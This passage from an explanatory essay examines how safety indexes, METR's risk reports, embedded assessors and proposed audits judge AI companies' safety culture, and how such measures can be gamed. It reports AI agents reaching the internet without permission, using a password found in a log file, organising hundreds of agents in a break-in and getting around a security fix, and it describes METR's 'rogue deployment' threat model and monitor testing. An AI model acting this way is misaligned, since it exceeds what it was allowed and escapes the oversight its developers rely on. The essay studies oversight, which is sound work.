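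Answering the survey can also help a company's grades by filling gaps in the public record. For example, 16 of the 34 questions were about whistleblowing policies. But careful companies may simply be more willing to answer, and answering does not guarantee a good grade. Z.ai answered and got an F for governance, lower than the D− given to Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer.

Few of the 37 indicators have much to do with culture, and many cover topics such as watermarking, user privacy and military work. The most relevant is probably the one on reporting culture and whistleblowing track record, which lets reviewers consider how a company has treated people who spoke up. The reviewers thought Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

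The institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because the company ran a broad range of tests and worked with outside testers. Yet by 3 June, when the institute stopped collecting evidence, a team at OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission. The reviewers could hardly have learned this from public documents.

So the index mainly measures disclosure and written policy. It still helps identify companies that retreat from their pledges, since anyone can compare this year's published pledge with last year's. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlights the reviewers' finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

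Mistral complained that the index doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The company makes open models, which users can download and modify. That might excuse a low grade for controlling how people use a model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published a full safety framework.

### What companies tell METR

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the risk from AI agents inside their companies for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. METR assessed companies instead of single models, so it can repeat the assessment even if no one has released a new product. It tested the companies' most capable internal models and could read the models' raw chains of thought. It relied on the companies' own accounts for much of the other information, such as how they used and monitored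 their agents.

METR asked whether agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. Means are the harmful things agents can do, motive is whether they might try, and opportunity is whether they could succeed despite the safeguards. In the earlier example of the stray password, the agent's skill at navigating the company's systems is a means, its drive to finish the job is a motive, and the password in the log file is an opportunity.

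METR concluded that agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand strong security and monitoring. It expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. The Hugging Face break-in in July roughly fits this judgement. Hundreds of agents organised themselves without OpenAI noticing, but OpenAI could still shut them down once it understood what was happening. The fit is only rough because OpenAI had started those agents itself.

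The four companies could not block the report, but they had a lot of influence over it. Each could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company began and dropped out. The companies could also redact anything non-public, and METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it needs good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies, though someone trying to judge safety culture would want them.

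METR also reviews the Risk Reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough. In its original review of the February report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the evidence behind its reviews: five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Anthropic supplied all of this evidence, though it is much more than the public gets.

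METR's *Updates* page lists two reviews of Anthropic's August report, one on misalignment in high-stakes settings (20 October) and one on automated research (5 November). The second shows how an accurate public statement can mislead readers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two.

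METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A doubling in the speed of AI progress is part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research, and a reader of the public version would not have known how close Anthropic thought it was to that doubling.

### Assessors inside the company

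An embedded assessor can see things that a company would never think to put in a report. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes outsiders who observe models during training, follow decisions about how to build and release them, and talk directly to staff. That access would let them learn much more about the company's safety culture than someone who only reviews documents.

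Six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic since October, with company hardware, office space and broad access to its systems. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may object to these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

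Few outsiders get such good terms. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and METR is in the highest. The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio is in the lowest, where assessors investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Assessors in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what assessors could publish, because they feared the findings might reveal trade secrets.

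Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that the company won't be able to silence the assessors. They can publish their conclusions, but Anthropic can redact their evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing. But they have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

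OpenAI's agreements of 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and examine samples of the model's saved versions and task attempts, and of OpenAI's monitoring records. An Apollo team of six will spend four months studying whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not of findings simply because they are unfavourable.

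Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objecting that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

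OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to talk to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Its terms may be good enough for studying a training run, but they are poorly suited to judging culture. The employee most worth hearing from may be afraid of the company finding out that they spoke, especially after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

Terms can also improve from one project to the next. METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities when they tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they could publish only a broad summary of their 61-page report, could not disclose OpenAI's redactions and had not verified its fixes.

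### Who pays

METR states on its *Featured Research* page that it accepts no payment for this work, although companies have given it free access to their models. In August it reported raising around $71 million in commitments in six months. Anthropic, by contrast, pays the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will test Anthropic's models and safeguards. When Anthropic announced the deal, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.

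Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors shouldn't have significant commercial ties of this kind. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is awkward for a similar reason. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

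Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the companies they evaluate. But an assessor that takes no money from companies can still depend on them for access. METR has admitted that needing companies to let it back in affects what it publishes. A law guaranteeing access for assessors would help with this more than a new source of funding.

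### How auditors might judge culture

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company as a whole, because someone who tests only the model might conclude that it is safe without noticing that the company gives it too much access or ignores its own alerts. Auditors could also read records of how the company makes decisions and interview its staff. How much they see would depend on the audit's scope and the level of assurance it is meant to provide.

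Governance and safety culture change slowly, so Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors assess them in depth at regular intervals. A new release or a serious incident would trigger an extra review, and software would continuously check for faster changes, such as new settings. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions no longer held. For instance, an auditor who approved a company's oversight of ten agents would have to reassess it once the company was running a thousand.

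Auditors would also choose their own criteria instead of checking only what the company selected. Brundage and colleagues want the criteria protected against gaming, since a company that knows which records an auditor will read can tidy those and neglect the rest. Other safeguards would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor and require a waiting period before people move between auditing and industry. The board and executives would receive the full report even if the public saw only a redacted version. An official body would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

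These are sensible precautions, and financial auditors already work under similar ones. Several of the paper's authors work for METR or Apollo, which could gain influence if companies had to accept audits. That is a reason to look carefully at their case for audits, but it doesn't explain why they also demand restrictions on auditors.

The recent arrangements show how much outside scrutiny companies will accept voluntarily. Anthropic's terms with METR come fairly close to providing the access that an audit of safety culture would need, but keep most of the key evidence from the public. OpenAI's terms let assessors investigate a training run in some depth but restrict the staff interviews that such an audit would require.

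### Four measures and how to game them

An assessor who could interview staff and read internal records could combine four measures that draw on practice in older industries and computer security.

The assessor could run the same anonymous staff survey twice a year. "Have you kept a safety concern to yourself in the past six months?" is a better question than "Do you feel comfortable raising concerns?" because it asks whether something happened. In other industries, survey scores predict later injuries only modestly, so a good score is only limited reassurance. Managers could raise the score by leaving out contractors or by hinting that a bad result would hurt the team. Unhappy staff may also not reply. If 60 of 100 people respond and 54 say they can speak up, the company can advertise a figure of 90%, although the true figure might be as low as 54%. The assessor should publish the response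 rate and also survey former staff.

Another measure is the time from finding a serious flaw to fixing it. A flaw should count as fixed only when someone outside the repair team has tried new attacks and failed. Otherwise OpenAI's repair in early July would have counted as a quick success, although agents got around it in less than two days. A company could also improve its figures by reclassifying a serious flaw as minor, or by asking testers not to file a report until a fix is ready.

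Averages can also be misleading. If a company fixes nine flaws in two days each and leaves the tenth open for a year, its average time for completed fixes is still two days. The assessor should list every open flaw with its age and the severity the tester first gave it.

Near-miss reports are harder to interpret, because a rise might mean that agents are misbehaving more or that staff have become more willing to report it. To tell which, the assessor could search a random sample of agents' records. If the search finds 50 unauthorised actions and staff had already reported 10 of them, the reporting rate is 20%. If that rate rises over the years, staff are probably noticing more or hiding less. A company could game the count by submitting hundreds of trivial reports, or by defining a near miss so narrowly that an agent using a borrowed password doesn't qualify. It could also keep poor records,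 so that a search finds little. The assessor should choose the definition and the sample, and treat missing records as a finding.

Delayed releases are the most direct evidence of how a company weighs safety against speed. But a company could set an impossible launch date and take credit for postponing it, or blame safety for a delay it needed anyway to fix an ordinary bug. Counting delays would also penalise a company that catches problems early enough to launch on time. A better measure would be how often safety staff asked for a delay or stronger safeguards and how often executives agreed. The assessor would need to see those requests when staff made them, because people may describe them differently after the launch.

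Executives could still achieve a perfect record by discouraging staff from asking for delays. The survey question about withheld concerns might expose this, which is one reason to read the four measures together rather than combine them into a single score. If reported near misses fall, fixes get faster and nobody asks for a delay, the company may have become safer. But if the survey's response rate has also halved, the assessor should suspect that people have stopped raising concerns.

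It is not yet clear whether these measures would predict accidents at an AI company. BP's falling injury rate seemed encouraging until the refinery exploded. An assessor could start by reconstructing the figures for OpenAI in the months before the Hugging Face break-in and comparing them with those of a developer that ran similar tests without an incident.
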